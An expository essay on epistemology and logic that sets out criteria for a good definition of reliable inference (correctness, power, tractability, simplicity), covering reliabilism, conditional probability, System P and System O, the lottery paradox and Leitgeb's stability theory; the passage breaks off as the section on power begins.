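# What a good definition of reliable inference must achieve: correctness, power, tractability and simplicity

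## Reliable inference and the four demands on its definition

A theory of reliable inference describes which steps from one belief to another a thinker can trust. It belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to logic. It centres on a definition of reliability, a rule that sorts inferences into reliable and unreliable ones. A weak definition admits many inferences, including some that often fail, while a strong one may admit only inferences that teach nobody anything. Even a definition that avoids both problems can be useless in practice if finding the reliable inferences takes too long or requires a mind far more complex than those making the inferences.

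An agent makes an inference when it comes to believe one thing because it believes another. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb (2004), in *Inference on the Low Level*, gives the example of a cat that sees a bird picking grains from the dirt and infers that the bird can fly. The cat cannot offer an argument and presumably does no explicit logical reasoning. Leitgeb calls such steps low-level inferences and thinks that people make them too, usually without noticing. In high-level inference, according to a review of *Inference on the Low Level* on the mathematics portal MaRDI, the agent attends to the reasons and the intermediate steps.

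The words "because of it" matter because a person can believe something that follows from their other beliefs without having inferred it from them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Arthur justifiably believes two things that together entail a third, but then comes to believe the third out of wishful thinking. An inference is an event in an agent and has causes, whereas logic only relates statements to one another. Leitgeb therefore explains inference in purely causal terms, without requiring that the step be a good one. It is right to define inference this way before defining reliability, because a definition of reliability must distinguish good inferences from bad ones, and both must therefore count as inferences.

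Some philosophers think causation is not enough for inference. They reserve the word for steps in which the thinker also takes the premises to support the conclusion, which probably excludes the cat. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues against any such demand for self-awareness. She holds that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. This dispute matters little for a theory of reliability, because the cat's step succeeds or fails at some rate whatever we call it.

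### Reliabilism and conditional reliability

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman gave its best-known statement in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He wanted to explain when a belief is justified without using "justified", "evidence" or any similar word in the explanation.

Goldman first considered accounts of justification that ignore how a belief came about. One of his counterexamples is a bad inference to a conclusion that nobody can believe falsely. Humperdink has been studying logic with Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud teaches that any "or" statement with at least forty distinct parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes across a statement with forty parts, the seventh of which is "I exist", and believes it because of Fraud's rule. A person has to exist to believe this statement,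 so it is true whenever someone believes it. Humperdink hasn't noticed that. His belief is still unjustified, and Goldman concludes that justification must depend on what causes a belief.

Goldman looked for the good causes of belief by comparing wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalization, which often produce false beliefs, with perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection, which mostly produce true ones. Reliability, as a first approximation, is the tendency to produce true beliefs. Both reliability and justification come in degrees. A conclusion about a population is better justified when it is drawn from a random or varied sample than from a biased one, because inferences from random or varied samples go wrong less often. Goldman declined to say how reliable a process must be to justify a belief, but he held that it need not be perfect, so a justified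 belief can be false.

A process in this theory is a type of operation that turns inputs into outputs. It has to be a type because a single inference is either right or wrong, so it can't have a success rate such as 80%. The rate depends heavily on how broadly we define the type and on the situations in which we count its successes.

The first approximation fails for inference because good reasoning from false premises will often yield false conclusions. Imagine a cat in a garden full of plastic decoys. On 100 occasions it believes that it sees a bird and infers that the thing can fly. Only 40 of the things are birds, and 39 of those can fly. Measured by its outputs alone, the inference is right only 39% of the time, because the cat so often mistakes decoys for birds. But the inference itself is good, since it is right on 39 of the 40 occasions when the input was true.

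Goldman's name for the second measure is conditional reliability. A process has it if, starting from true beliefs, it arrives at true beliefs often enough. Cases in which it started from a false belief do not count either way. He needed the notion for memory as well, since memory can only preserve the truth of a belief that was true to begin with. The finished theory then has two principles:

- If a belief results from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs, such as perception, the belief is justified.
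- If a belief results from a conditionally reliable process that does take beliefs as inputs, and those beliefs are themselves justified, the new belief is justified.

By applying the principles repeatedly, we can trace each justified belief back through sound steps to processes that did not start from any belief.

Humperdink's conclusion fails the second principle however good Fraud's rule is, because his belief in the rule is one of the inputs to his reasoning and nothing justifies that belief. The rule itself may be better than Goldman makes it look, since forty independent claims, each as likely to be true as false, are all false together only about once in a trillion cases. Whether a step is good is therefore a separate question from whether its inputs are justified. Goldman described a variant, "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism", in which we judge only the last step, by whether the agent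 did well given the beliefs it started from. He thought this too weak to explain knowledge, but it is about right for a definition of reliable inference, because such a definition has to judge the step.

Some of reliabilism's well-known difficulties affect inference more than others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so, and who one day comes to believe that the President is in New York. Most people hesitate to call that belief justified, and the same objection applies to the cat, which has no grounds for trusting its own inferences. A reliabilist about low-level inference has to accept that such inferences can still be justified. Leitgeb accepts this. According to the MaRDI review, he argues that the concepts for studying low-level inferences must be externalist, meaning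 that facts outside the agent's view can settle whether the agent is justified.

In the other famous case, a demon feeds people false experiences exactly like ordinary ones. Their perception is then unreliable, although their beliefs seem as justified as anyone's. According to the encyclopedia, Jack Lyons pointed out in 2013 that the victims' inferences still come from conditionally reliable processes, since the demon corrupts only the inputs to those processes.

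### Conditional probability and default conditionals

Conditional reliability has a direct counterpart in probability theory. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of the A-cases that are also B-cases:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than zero.

In a flock of 1,000 birds, 990 fly and 10 are penguins, which do not. The probability that an animal flies, given that it is a bird in this flock, is 990/1,000, or 0.99. This is also the conditional reliability of the cat's inference over the flock, because conditional reliability is the proportion of true outputs among the cases with a true input.

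A default conditional is a statement of the form "if A, then normally B", such as "if it is a bird, then normally it flies". Leitgeb calls these statements "normic conditionals". A default conditional is often taken to mean that the probability of B given A is high. A single penguin refutes "all birds fly" but not the default. The order of A and B matters a lot, since every penguin in the flock is a bird, but the probability that a bird is a penguin is only 0.01.

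A high conditional probability is a better test of an inference than a high probability for the "if ... then" statement of elementary logic. In elementary logic, "if it is a penguin, it flies" is true of anything that either isn't a penguin or flies. That covers 990 of the 1,000 birds, so the statement has a probability of 0.99, even though no penguin flies. The conditional probability of flying given that the bird is a penguin is, correctly, 0.

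The flock also shows why default inference needs its own logic. Given "it is a bird", the conclusion "it flies" is right 99 times in 100, but given "it is a bird and it is a penguin", it is never right. Such inference is nonmonotonic, meaning that an agent may have to withdraw a conclusion when it learns more, even though its earlier premises are still true. In deductive inference, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

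### How Leitgeb's book joins the two subjects

*Inference on the Low Level* developed from Leitgeb's 2001 doctoral thesis at the University of Salzburg and combines reliabilism with the logic of default conditionals in 27 chapters. The first part explains belief and inference in causal terms. The second part, on justification, opens with general remarks (chapter 5) and an informal account of the theory (chapter 6), then discusses reliability (chapter 7) and presents a theory of justified inference (chapter 8). We would expect a reliabilist to discuss reliability before justified inference, since reliability is supposed to explain justification.

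Leitgeb's notion of reliability is qualitative, whereas Goldman's is put in terms of proportions. The third part of the book explains this notion using deductive and nonmonotonic logic, and distinguishes absolute from high reliability. These two kinds of reliability pair naturally with the two logics, because deductive inference never leads from truth to falsehood and good nonmonotonic inference seldom does. The fourth part considers what sort of mechanism could draw such inferences, and an appendix relates the theory to Goldman's.

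### The definition, the rules and the agent

The definition of reliability, a system of inference rules, and the agent that draws the inferences are three different things that are easily confused. Suppose an inference from A to B is defined as reliable if P(B | A) is at least 0.95. The inference from "bird" to "flies" then passes, and the inference from "penguin" to "flies" fails. The definition sorts inferences into reliable and unreliable, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the reliable ones.

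A system of rules is one such method. In the logic of default conditionals, a rule derives new defaults from ones already accepted. A rule can produce defaults that fail the definition. For example, the rule that turns "if A, then normally B" into "if A and C, then normally B" has a valid counterpart in elementary logic, but applied to the flock, it leads from "birds normally fly", at 0.99, to "birds that are penguins normally fly", at 0. The sensible response is to drop the rule and keep the definition. A system's rules can also be so cautious that they miss many of the inferences that would pass.

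The cat neither calculates probabilities nor applies rules to conditionals, but its inferences may still agree with what some system of rules allows. Leitgeb proved in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* that this agreement can be exact for inhibition nets, which are simple networks of on-off nodes that can activate other nodes or block connections. So a result about rules doesn't automatically describe what goes on inside an agent, and a simple agent may be able to do what looks like complicated logic.

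### The four criteria

A good definition of reliability has to meet four demands:

- Correctness: the inferences that count as reliable seldom lead from a true belief to a false one.
- Power: enough informative inferences count as reliable, and not only trivial ones.
- Tractability: an agent can generate the reliable inferences with a feasible amount of time and memory.
- Simplicity: an agent of low complexity can produce reliable inferences.

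Correctness and power concern the definition directly. Given the facts about the world, the definition determines which inferences count as reliable, and therefore how often they fail and how much the agent learns from them. Tractability concerns the system of rules or other procedure that generates the inferences, and simplicity concerns the agent. These last two still count for or against a definition, because a definition that no workable procedure and no plausible agent could satisfy is of little use to anyone who has to act on beliefs. Goldman, too, later used power and speed, along with reliability, as standards for judging mental processes.

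Tractability and simplicity are different demands, and an agent can meet either without meeting the other. A very simple machine can need centuries to reach an answer, while an agent with an enormous table of stored answers can reply at once but is not simple. A short definition does not guarantee a simple agent either. The threshold of 0.95 can be stated in one line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have usually counted the simplicity of reliabilism in its favour, but neither fact limits how complex an agent must be to draw the inferences.

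Extreme definitions show why no single criterion is enough. One extreme is to count any inference as reliable if it is right more often than not. If 510 of the 1,000 birds are female, the inference from "it is a bird" to "it is female" is then reliable. An agent that trusts it will reach a conclusion about the sex of every bird it meets, but will be wrong about 490 of the 1,000. This definition provides plenty of power but hardly any correctness. The encyclopedia's outline of reliabilism puts the required proportion of true beliefs well above one half, presumably because of cases like this one.

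The definition at the other end lets an agent only repeat a premise, so from "it is a bird" the agent may conclude only "it is a bird". Goldman treats something close to this as a real mental process, by which a person who believes that Lincoln was born in 1809 goes on believing it later. This is useful in memory, but an agent that could make no other inferences would be hopeless. The definition is perfectly correct, takes almost no time to apply and needs almost no machinery, so only the demand for power rules it out. A cat with this definition built in would never expect a bird to take off, however many birds it had watched.

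## Correctness: how weak definitions admit risky inferences

An agent can avoid error by only repeating its premises, but to learn anything from its inferences it usually has to accept some risk. Definitions of reliability differ in how much risk they allow. A single inference is unsafe if it fails too often, but a chain of inferences can be unsafe even when each step is quite safe, because small risks add up when an agent uses one conclusion as a premise for the next. Most of the formal results on correctness concern chains.

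### Five candidate definitions

The main candidates, roughly from the strongest to the weakest, count an inference from A to B as reliable under these conditions:

- Truth in every case: B is true in every case in which A is true. The inference from "penguin" to "bird" passes, but a single penguin makes the inference from "bird" to "flies" fail.
- Probability as near to 1 as we wish: given some default conditionals that we already accept, we can bring the probability of B given A as close to 1 as we like by requiring high enough probabilities of those defaults.
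- Truth in all the most normal cases: we rank the cases by how normal they are, and B is true in all the most normal cases in which A is true. If penguins rank as abnormal birds, "bird, so flies" passes.
- Probability above a fixed threshold: P(B | A) is at least 0.95, say.
- Bare majority: P(B | A) is more than one half.

The ranking is rough partly because what is normal isn't always frequent. In one sense of "normally", sea turtles normally live for decades, although most hatchlings die young. An inference from "turtle hatchling" to "will live for decades" could be right in all the most normal cases and still fail most of the time. Truth in the most normal cases therefore gives correctness only if those cases are also common.

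The philosopher Ernest Adams, in *The Logic of Conditionals*, arrived at the definition based on probabilities near 1 by asking when it is sensible to bet on an "if ... then" statement. Such a bet normally lapses if the "if" part turns out to be false. Otherwise it wins or loses according to whether the "then" part is true. Adams proposed that someone who is not certain of the statement may still assert it when the bet is much more likely to win than to lose, which amounts to a high conditional probability. An inference from some premises to a conclusion is reasonable, in his sense, if it meets this condition:

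For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever each premise has probability at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has probability at least 1 − ε.

Anyone who wants a conclusion with a probability of 0.99 can always get it by requiring premises that are probable enough. The definition does not specify how probable they must be, and the required probability differs from one inference to another.

Adams's definition is weaker than requiring truth in every case when we judge a step such as "bird, so flies", but stricter when we judge steps from one conditional to another. Adams proved that every inference that passes his test is also valid in elementary logic, but many valid inferences fail it. This is because elementary logic guarantees the conclusion only when the premises are certain, and a rule that is safe when they have probability 1 may be very unsafe when they have probability 0.99.

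### How uncertainty adds up

The basic result on chains concerns ordinary deductive inference from premises that are probable but not certain. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. If a conclusion follows logically from some premises, its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs:

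u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + u(premise 2) + ... + u(premise n).

The proof is that if the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

If a valid argument has two premises with a probability of 0.9 each, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8. Textbook arguments in logic have two to four premises, so they are unlikely to lead from very probable premises to a very improbable conclusion. Arguments with many premises can easily do so. With ten premises at 0.9 each, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

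Adams and Levine also show that this bound can be reached. If the conclusion needs every premise, some assignment of probabilities makes its uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to 1 if the sum is more than 1. It equals the sum when no two premises are false together, because each premise's uncertainty then counts in full.

A conclusion that doesn't need every premise can have a much higher guaranteed probability than one that does. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. Suppose each report has a probability of 0.98. The conclusion "exactly 629 of them are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 reports. Their uncertainties, 0.02 each, add up to 20, so the conclusion's guaranteed probability is zero. "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are wrong. On average, 12.58 of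 them are wrong, so the probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 12.58/30, or about 0.42. The weaker conclusion therefore has a guaranteed probability of about 0.58.

That is still not much, and most people would trust the weaker conclusion far more than this. They probably assume that the errors are independent, so that one person's false report does not make another's more likely. The probability that at least 600 are Democrats is then above 0.999. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, based on experience rather than logic. They call a logically valid inference "deceptively deductive" if its safety depends on such an assumption. An agent that relies on a valid argument from many uncertain premises may be trusting an unchecked assumption about the world.

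### System P and its losses

Default conditionals need bounds of their own, because their probabilities are conditional. The best-known set of rules for them is System P, which Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor published in 1990. Its basic rules are:

- Reflexivity: we may always accept "if A, then normally A".
- Left equivalence: we may replace the "if" part of a default with a logically equivalent statement.
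- Right weakening: from "if A, then normally B" we may infer "if A, then normally C" whenever C follows logically from B.
- Very cautious monotony: from "if A, then normally B and C" we may infer "if A and B, then normally C".
- Conjunction: from "if A, then normally B" and "if A, then normally C" we may infer "if A, then normally B and C".
- Disjunction of antecedents: from "if A, then normally C" and "if B, then normally C" we may infer "if A or B, then normally C".

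Two other well-known rules, cut and cautious monotony, follow from these. The system has two different justifications. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor showed that its rules fit a definition based on truth in the most normal cases. According to David Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Adams and later Judea Pearl showed that the same rules fit the definition based on probabilities as close to 1 as we wish. This agreement supports the system, but we cannot infer from it how probable a conclusion is when the premises have an ordinary probability such as 0.9.

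That requires the guaranteed lower bound, which is the lowest probability the conclusion can have given the probabilities of the premises. In the formulas below, r and s are the probabilities of the first and second premises.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Guaranteed lower bound | With r = s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Birds fly; birds build nests | Birds fly and build nests | r + s − 1 | 0.8 |
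| Cut | Birds fly; flying birds build nests | Birds build nests | rs | 0.81 |
| Cautious monotony | Birds fly; birds build nests | Flying birds build nests | 1 − (1 − s)/r | 0.889 |
| Disjunction of antecedents | Cliff birds fly; island birds fly | Cliff or island birds fly | rs/(r + s − rs) | 0.818 |

We can check each number by finding the worst possible flock. For conjunction, this is a flock of 100 birds in which 10 do not fly and another 10 do not build nests, so only 80 do both. The same flock is the worst case for cautious monotony, since 80 of the 90 flying birds build nests, or 0.889. For cut, 90 of 100 birds fly and 81 of those build nests. If none of the flightless birds builds a nest, only 81 of the 100 birds do.

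For disjunction, suppose that 90 birds live on the cliffs of an island and can fly. Another ten live on cliffs elsewhere and ten live inland on the island, and none of these 20 can fly. So 90 of the 100 cliff birds and 90 of the 100 island birds can fly, but only 90 of all 110 birds can, a proportion of 0.818. The proportion cannot be lower when both premises are at 0.9, because the failures in each group number at most one ninth of the successes in that group. Makinson gives the bound rs, which is 0.81 here, and asks whether a tighter one exists, which this counting argument shows it does.

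None of these losses is alarming by itself, but they add up when an agent applies the rules repeatedly, especially when it combines conclusions. If a conclusion needs 20 premises and we want to guarantee it a probability of 0.9, the premises' uncertainties can total at most 0.1. If the premises are equally probable, each needs a probability of at least 0.995. Assuming independence hardly helps, since each would still need about 0.9947. An agent that accepts beliefs at a threshold of 0.9 must therefore hold each one to a much higher standard if it wants to combine 20 of them safely.

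### System O and the fixed threshold

We could avoid these losses by keeping only rules whose conclusion is always at least as probable as the least probable premise. Then, if every premise is above the threshold, every conclusion will be too, whatever the threshold is and however long the chain of inferences. System O, which James Hawthorne introduced in 1996, consists of rules of this kind. In *The Quantitative/Qualitative Watershed for Rules of Uncertain Inference*, Hawthorne and Makinson (2007) then studied where the rules that suit probabilities differ from those that suit qualitative ideas like normality.

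The system keeps the first four rules of System P. Each has at most one premise, and none yields a conclusion less probable than its premise. In very cautious monotony, for example, the premise's probability is the share of A-cases in which B and C both hold. The conclusion's probability has the same numerator, but its denominator is the number of cases in which A and B both hold, which cannot be larger than the number of A-cases. The probability therefore stays the same or goes up.

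The other two rules of System P lose probability, and System O contains weaker versions of them. Exclusive disjunction lets us infer "if A or B, then normally C" from "if A, then normally C" and "if B, then normally C" only when A and B cannot both be true. The probability of C given "A or B" is then a weighted average of the two original probabilities, so it lies between them. The island example lost probability because the same 90 flying birds counted towards both premises but only once towards the conclusion.

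Weak conjunction allows us to add C to the conclusion of "if A, then normally B" only if C is certain given A. Formally, this condition is the default "if A and not C, then normally C". C is false whenever "A and not C" is true, so this default can pass a threshold only if "A and not C" has probability zero. By convention, a conditional passes when its "if" part has probability zero.

Adding the ordinary conjunction rule to System O destroys the guarantee. In the flock of 100 birds, "birds fly" and "birds build nests" both meet a threshold of 0.9, but "birds fly and build nests" has a probability of only 0.8. Adding conjunction also admits other risky rules, since Hawthorne and Makinson showed that unrestricted disjunction, cut and cautious monotony all follow from System O once it has conjunction. The addition therefore turns System O into System P.

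Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that System O contained every rule of the usual kind, with finitely many premises, whose conclusion meets a fixed threshold whenever its premises do. Paris and Simmonds refuted this in 2009 by finding an infinite family of further rules. One of the simplest concerns three non-overlapping groups, such as robins, wrens and finches. If "robins or wrens normally fly", "wrens or finches normally fly" and "robins or finches normally fly" all meet the threshold, then so does "robins, wrens or finches normally fly". Each bird is counted in two of the three premises, so the overall proportion that fly can't be below the threshold unless the proportion in at least one premise is. Mathematicians took 13 years to settle the question, even though this rule takes only a line to check, so we can't assume that intuition will find all the safe rules.

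Makinson still allows agents to use conjunction, but he calls it a "lossy" rule, by analogy with digital image compression that slightly reduces quality, and gives a way to track the loss. We start with the uncertainty of each premise. When we apply conjunction to two conclusions, we add their uncertainties. When we apply a two-premise rule of System O, we take the larger uncertainty, and the one-premise rules leave the number unchanged. The final number is an upper limit on the uncertainty of the last conclusion. This seems the most sensible policy for an agent that can keep such records. A cat presumably can't, so it would need very safe inferences or short chains of them.

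### Strengthening the antecedent

For some rules, keeping track of the loss does not help, because a single application can reduce the probability to 0. The clearest example is strengthening the antecedent, which took us from "birds normally fly", at 0.99, to "birds that are penguins normally fly", at 0. Unless the premise is certain, this rule guarantees no positive lower bound on the conclusion's probability. In a flock of a million birds where the only one that can't fly is a penguin, the premise has a probability of 0.999999 and the conclusion still has a probability of 0.

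Cautious monotony looks similar but is much safer, because it lets us add a condition to the "if" part only when that condition is itself normal for the cases in question. From "birds normally fly" and "birds normally have feathers" we may infer "birds with feathers normally fly". We may not infer "birds that are penguins normally fly", because birds are not normally penguins. If a condition holds in 90% of cases, many exceptions among them would lower the overall success rate, but if it holds in only 1%, all of those cases can be exceptions while barely changing that rate.

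Adams made the same point with an election in which one candidate plans to retire to private life if his rival wins. It is reasonable to bet that he will retire if the rival wins, but not that he will retire if he dies before the election and the rival wins. Adams used a related example against transitivity, the rule that infers "if A, then C" from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". If the candidate dies before the election, the rival will win, and if the rival wins, the candidate will retire. Transitivity then yields a conclusion nobody would accept, that if the candidate dies before the election, he will retire. When Adams added transitivity to his own rules, every inference of elementary logic became derivable again, including the ones his test had ruled out.

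Johnson and Parikh defended a weakened form of strengthening in 2008. In Makinson's account, they argued that most added conditions do little harm. Suppose that the probability of flying given "bird" is at least 0.95 and we add a condition chosen at random from all possible ones. In about 99% of cases, say, the new probability will be at least 0.94. We would expect this from sampling. A random half of the flock of 1,000 contains about five of its ten penguins, so about 99% of the birds in that half can fly.

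Makinson replies that the remaining cases are too dangerous, since an agent may choose a disastrous condition innocently or an opponent in a debate may choose one on purpose. A further problem with the defence is that a rule that works for nearly all possible conditions may still fail for a large share of the conditions an agent is likely to meet. Agents learn facts that matter to flying, such as that a bird is a penguin, has a broken wing or is a day old, rather than random facts about birds.

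### The lottery paradox

An agent that accepts every conclusion whose probability is above some threshold cannot also accept every conjunction of those conclusions. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed this in 1961 with the lottery paradox.

Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, an agent that knows the rules may infer of each ticket that it will lose. If it joins these conclusions, it will believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose, even though it knows that one will win.

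The lottery is the worst case for Adams's bound, because no two tickets can win together. The probability that the first k tickets will all lose is exactly 1 − k/1,000. A conjunction of ten such conclusions just meets the threshold of 0.99, but adding an eleventh lowers its probability to 0.989, and including all 1,000 lowers it to zero. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. For a threshold of a bare majority, three tickets are enough, since each will lose with a probability of two thirds.

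In theory, the definitions near the top of the scale avoid the paradox. If one of 1,000 tickets is certain to win, the tickets cannot all have a probability of losing above 0.999. Adams's guarantee does not apply to these premises, because it requires probabilities that can all be brought as near to 1 as we wish. Makinson objects that this definition restores unlimited use of the conjunction rule and so brings the paradox back. He is right about any agent that accepts premises at 0.999 and then reasons with System P without accounting for the loss of probability, and real agents have to accept premises at some fixed probability.

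Requiring a conclusion to be true in all the most normal cases blocks the paradox earlier. If it is equally normal for any ticket to win, then "ticket 7 will lose" is false in one of the most normal cases, so the agent does not infer it.

Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up the conjunction rule, jokingly calling insistence on the rule "conjunctivitis". Others have held that we shouldn't believe a ticket will lose, or more generally that we should believe only what is certain. Kyburg answered in 1963 that if we believed only what is certain, we would have almost no beliefs about the world.

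The same problem arises without lotteries or exact numbers in the preface paradox, which Makinson described in 1965 without knowing of Kyburg's work. A careful author believes every statement in her book. She also believes, with good reason, the claim in her preface that some errors surely remain. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but she seems perfectly rational. She could give up the claim in the preface, but that would be overconfident. She could also delete statements until no errors were likely to be left, but then little of the book would remain.

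Makinson thinks it can be reasonable to live with such an inconsistency when it involves many beliefs and would be hard to remove. He adds that an agent in this position should use conjunction sparingly, which fits the bounds well. The author can safely combine two or three statements from her book, but she should not rely on all of them being true together.

### The lottery objection to a high success rate

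Kyburg's paradox is a problem for any theory that links belief to high probability. Jonathan Adler (2005) used a similar case against reliabilism in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*. He imagines a factory in which exactly one widget in every 1,000 has a defect. Two inspectors know this. Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK" without looking at it. Jones carefully tests each widget with a detector, but her judgments are wrong three times in 1,000, while Smith is wrong only once.

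Adler compares two widget inspectors, Smith and Jones, and thinks that only Jones can know that a widget is good. If a widget were defective, Smith would stamp it anyway, but Jones would almost certainly notice. Smith is entitled to be 99.9% confident that each widget is good, but not to accept outright that it is. If reliability is just a high proportion of true beliefs, as Adler takes most reliabilists to hold, then reliabilism seems to wrongly favour Smith.

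Juan Comesaña replies that we have to calculate the reliability of Jones's inference more carefully. Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, takes the relevant quantity to be the probability that the widget is good given the evidence that the inspector uses. For Jones, that evidence is the reading on the detector. If the detector is wrong about 0.3% of the good widgets and 0.3% of the defective ones, a million widgets will divide up as follows:

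| Detector reading | Good widgets | Defective widgets |
|---|---|---|
| "OK" | 996,003 | 3 |
| "Defect" | 2,997 | 997 |

When the detector reads "OK", Jones is wrong in 3 cases out of 996,006, so her inference has a reliability of about 0.999997, compared with 0.999 for Smith's. Jones is therefore more reliable than Smith when both judge a widget to be good. Her overall record is worse because three quarters of the "Defect" readings are false alarms.

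The table also explains a detail in Adler's story that seems to favour Smith. Smith offers to bet at even odds on any widget the two inspectors disagree about. They disagree only when Jones's detector reads "Defect", and Smith is right about 75% of those widgets, so he would make money. Jones can still be far more reliable when she says that a widget is good.

Comesaña also considers reading the figure of 0.003 to mean that a widget is good with a probability of 0.997 when the detector reads "OK". But the proportion of all widgets that are good is 0.999, so an "OK" reading would make it less likely that the widget was good. Such a detector is worse than none, and few people who understood this would still prefer Jones's judgment.

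Adler anticipated the calculation. He describes a third inspector, Brown, who combines the detector reading with the known rate of defects and gets the same 0.999997. Adler doubts that this helps the reliabilist, because Brown still has to decide what to think when the detector reads "Defect". If Brown accepts outright that the widget is defective, he is in Jones's position, and if he keeps some doubt, he is in Smith's. This is not a strong reply to a theory that judges one type of inference at a time, because such a theory can approve the inference from an "OK" reading and reject the inference from a "Defect" reading, which is right only a quarter of the time.

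Adler's more lasting point is that no success rate below 1 would entitle Smith to full belief. Smith's inference has the same form as the inference that a lottery ticket will lose, and we can bring its success rate as close to 1 as we like by reducing the rate of defects. But Adler distinguishes a method that is bound to fail in some cases from one that merely might. Smith's method guarantees one error in each batch of 1,000, whereas Jones could get every widget right.

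Many philosophers disagree and think that lottery beliefs can be justified even if they aren't knowledge. For those who side with Adler, Comesaña offers two other measures of reliability. One is how much the evidence raises the probability of the conclusion. Smith's evidence doesn't raise it, since it consists only of the general rate of defects, while Jones's "OK" reading raises it from 0.999 to 0.999997. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. The ratio is about 1 for Smith and 0.997/0.003, or about 332, for Jones.

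A high likelihood ratio is no substitute for a high success rate, however. A "Defect" reading also favours the conclusion that the widget is defective with a likelihood ratio of 332, yet that inference fails three times out of four. Comesaña recommends the ratio only where the conclusion has no probability apart from the evidence, and that restriction is important. At most, a definition should require sensitivity to the evidence in addition to a high success rate. Smith's inference is correct in the sense that matters here, because it seldom leads from truth to falsehood. Adler has shown that people want more than correctness from a belief before they call it knowledge.

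### Leitgeb's stability theory

A theory in Leitgeb's later work keeps the conjunction rule and also connects belief with high probability. The agent believes exactly what follows from its strongest belief. This strongest belief must be stable, meaning that its probability stays above one half whatever the agent might learn, provided that the new evidence is consistent with it. Any conjunction of the agent's beliefs also follows from the strongest belief and is therefore at least as probable, so the conjunction rule never leads to a belief with a probability of one half or less.

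When the number of cases is finite, a proposition is stable if its least probable case is more probable than all the cases outside it combined. This is enough because the worst evidence an agent could receive would rule out every case in the proposition except the least probable one, and leave open every case outside it.

Suppose that someone comes home to a broken vase. The culprit was the cat with a probability of 0.6, the wind with 0.25, a child with 0.1 or a burglar with 0.05. Four propositions pass the test:

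- "The cat did it" has a probability of 0.6, and the other cases add up to 0.4.
- "The cat or the wind did it" has a probability of 0.85. Its least probable case has 0.25, and the cases outside it add up to 0.15.
- "The cat, the wind or the child did it" has a probability of 0.95. Its least probable case has 0.1, and the burglar has 0.05.
- "One of the four did it" is certain, so nothing lies outside it.

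A high probability is not enough. "The cat, the wind or the burglar did it" has a probability of 0.9, but if the owner learned that the culprit was either the child or the burglar, its probability would drop to 0.05/0.15, or one third. The proposition is therefore not stable and cannot be the owner's strongest belief. "The cat or the wind did it" can be, even though its probability is lower, at 0.85.

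The example also shows how the theory reconciles the conjunction rule with a probability threshold. If the owner's strongest belief is that the cat or the wind did it, she believes exactly those propositions that have a probability of at least 0.85. A threshold of 0.85 is therefore compatible with the conjunction rule here. A threshold of 0.9 would break the rule, because it admits both "the cat, the wind or the child" and "the cat, the wind or the burglar" but not their conjunction, "the cat or the wind", which has a probability below 0.9. So the owner has to choose a threshold that suits the probabilities in each situation and can't fix one in advance for all of them.

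Stability alone does not guarantee correctness. Someone whose strongest belief is that the cat did it satisfies the theory, but in situations like this one she will be wrong four times out of ten. She can be more careful by choosing a weaker stable proposition. Alternatively, we could require the probability to stay above a threshold higher than one half, which leaves fewer propositions to choose from. At 0.9, only the certain proposition would qualify in this example.

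In a lottery with 1,000 equal tickets, the agent may believe only the certain proposition that one of the tickets will win, even with a threshold of one half. "Ticket 7 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, but its least probable case, in which some other particular ticket wins, has a probability of 0.001, the same as the case in which ticket 7 wins. If the agent learned that either ticket 7 or ticket 8 had won, the probability that ticket 7 had lost would be exactly one half, and it must be higher than that. Propositions that rule out more tickets fail by a wider margin.

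This removes the paradox and is consistent with Adler's view that Smith should not fully believe that a given widget is good. But the result depends on how finely the agent divides the cases. If the agent distinguishes only "ticket 7 wins" from "ticket 7 loses", the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999, and the belief that ticket 7 will lose is stable. Leitgeb accepts that rational belief depends on context in this way.

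The same thing happens to the cat's inference about birds. If the cat distinguishes only birds that fly from birds that don't, the probabilities in the flock of 1,000 are 0.99 and 0.01, and the belief that the next bird can fly is stable. But if the cat can tell all 1,000 birds apart, each bird has a probability of only 0.001, less than the ten penguins' combined 0.01, so the belief is no longer stable. It is hard to accept that a cat should lose a good inference by learning to recognize individual birds.

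## Power: how strong definitions leave only trivial inferences

Definitions of reliable inference that demand certainty rule out nearly everything an agent would want to infer, leaving only trivial inferences. Similarly, a cat that learns to tell every bird apart may avoid a few errors by giving up an inference that was right 99 times in 100. However, "trivial" can mean several things, and some inferences that look trivial are worth having.

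### What "trivial" means

In the narrowest sense, an inference is trivial if its conclusion repeats a premise. Many other inferences are also useless. For example, we can infer "it is a bird or a fish" from "it is a bird", but we learn nothing new by doing so.

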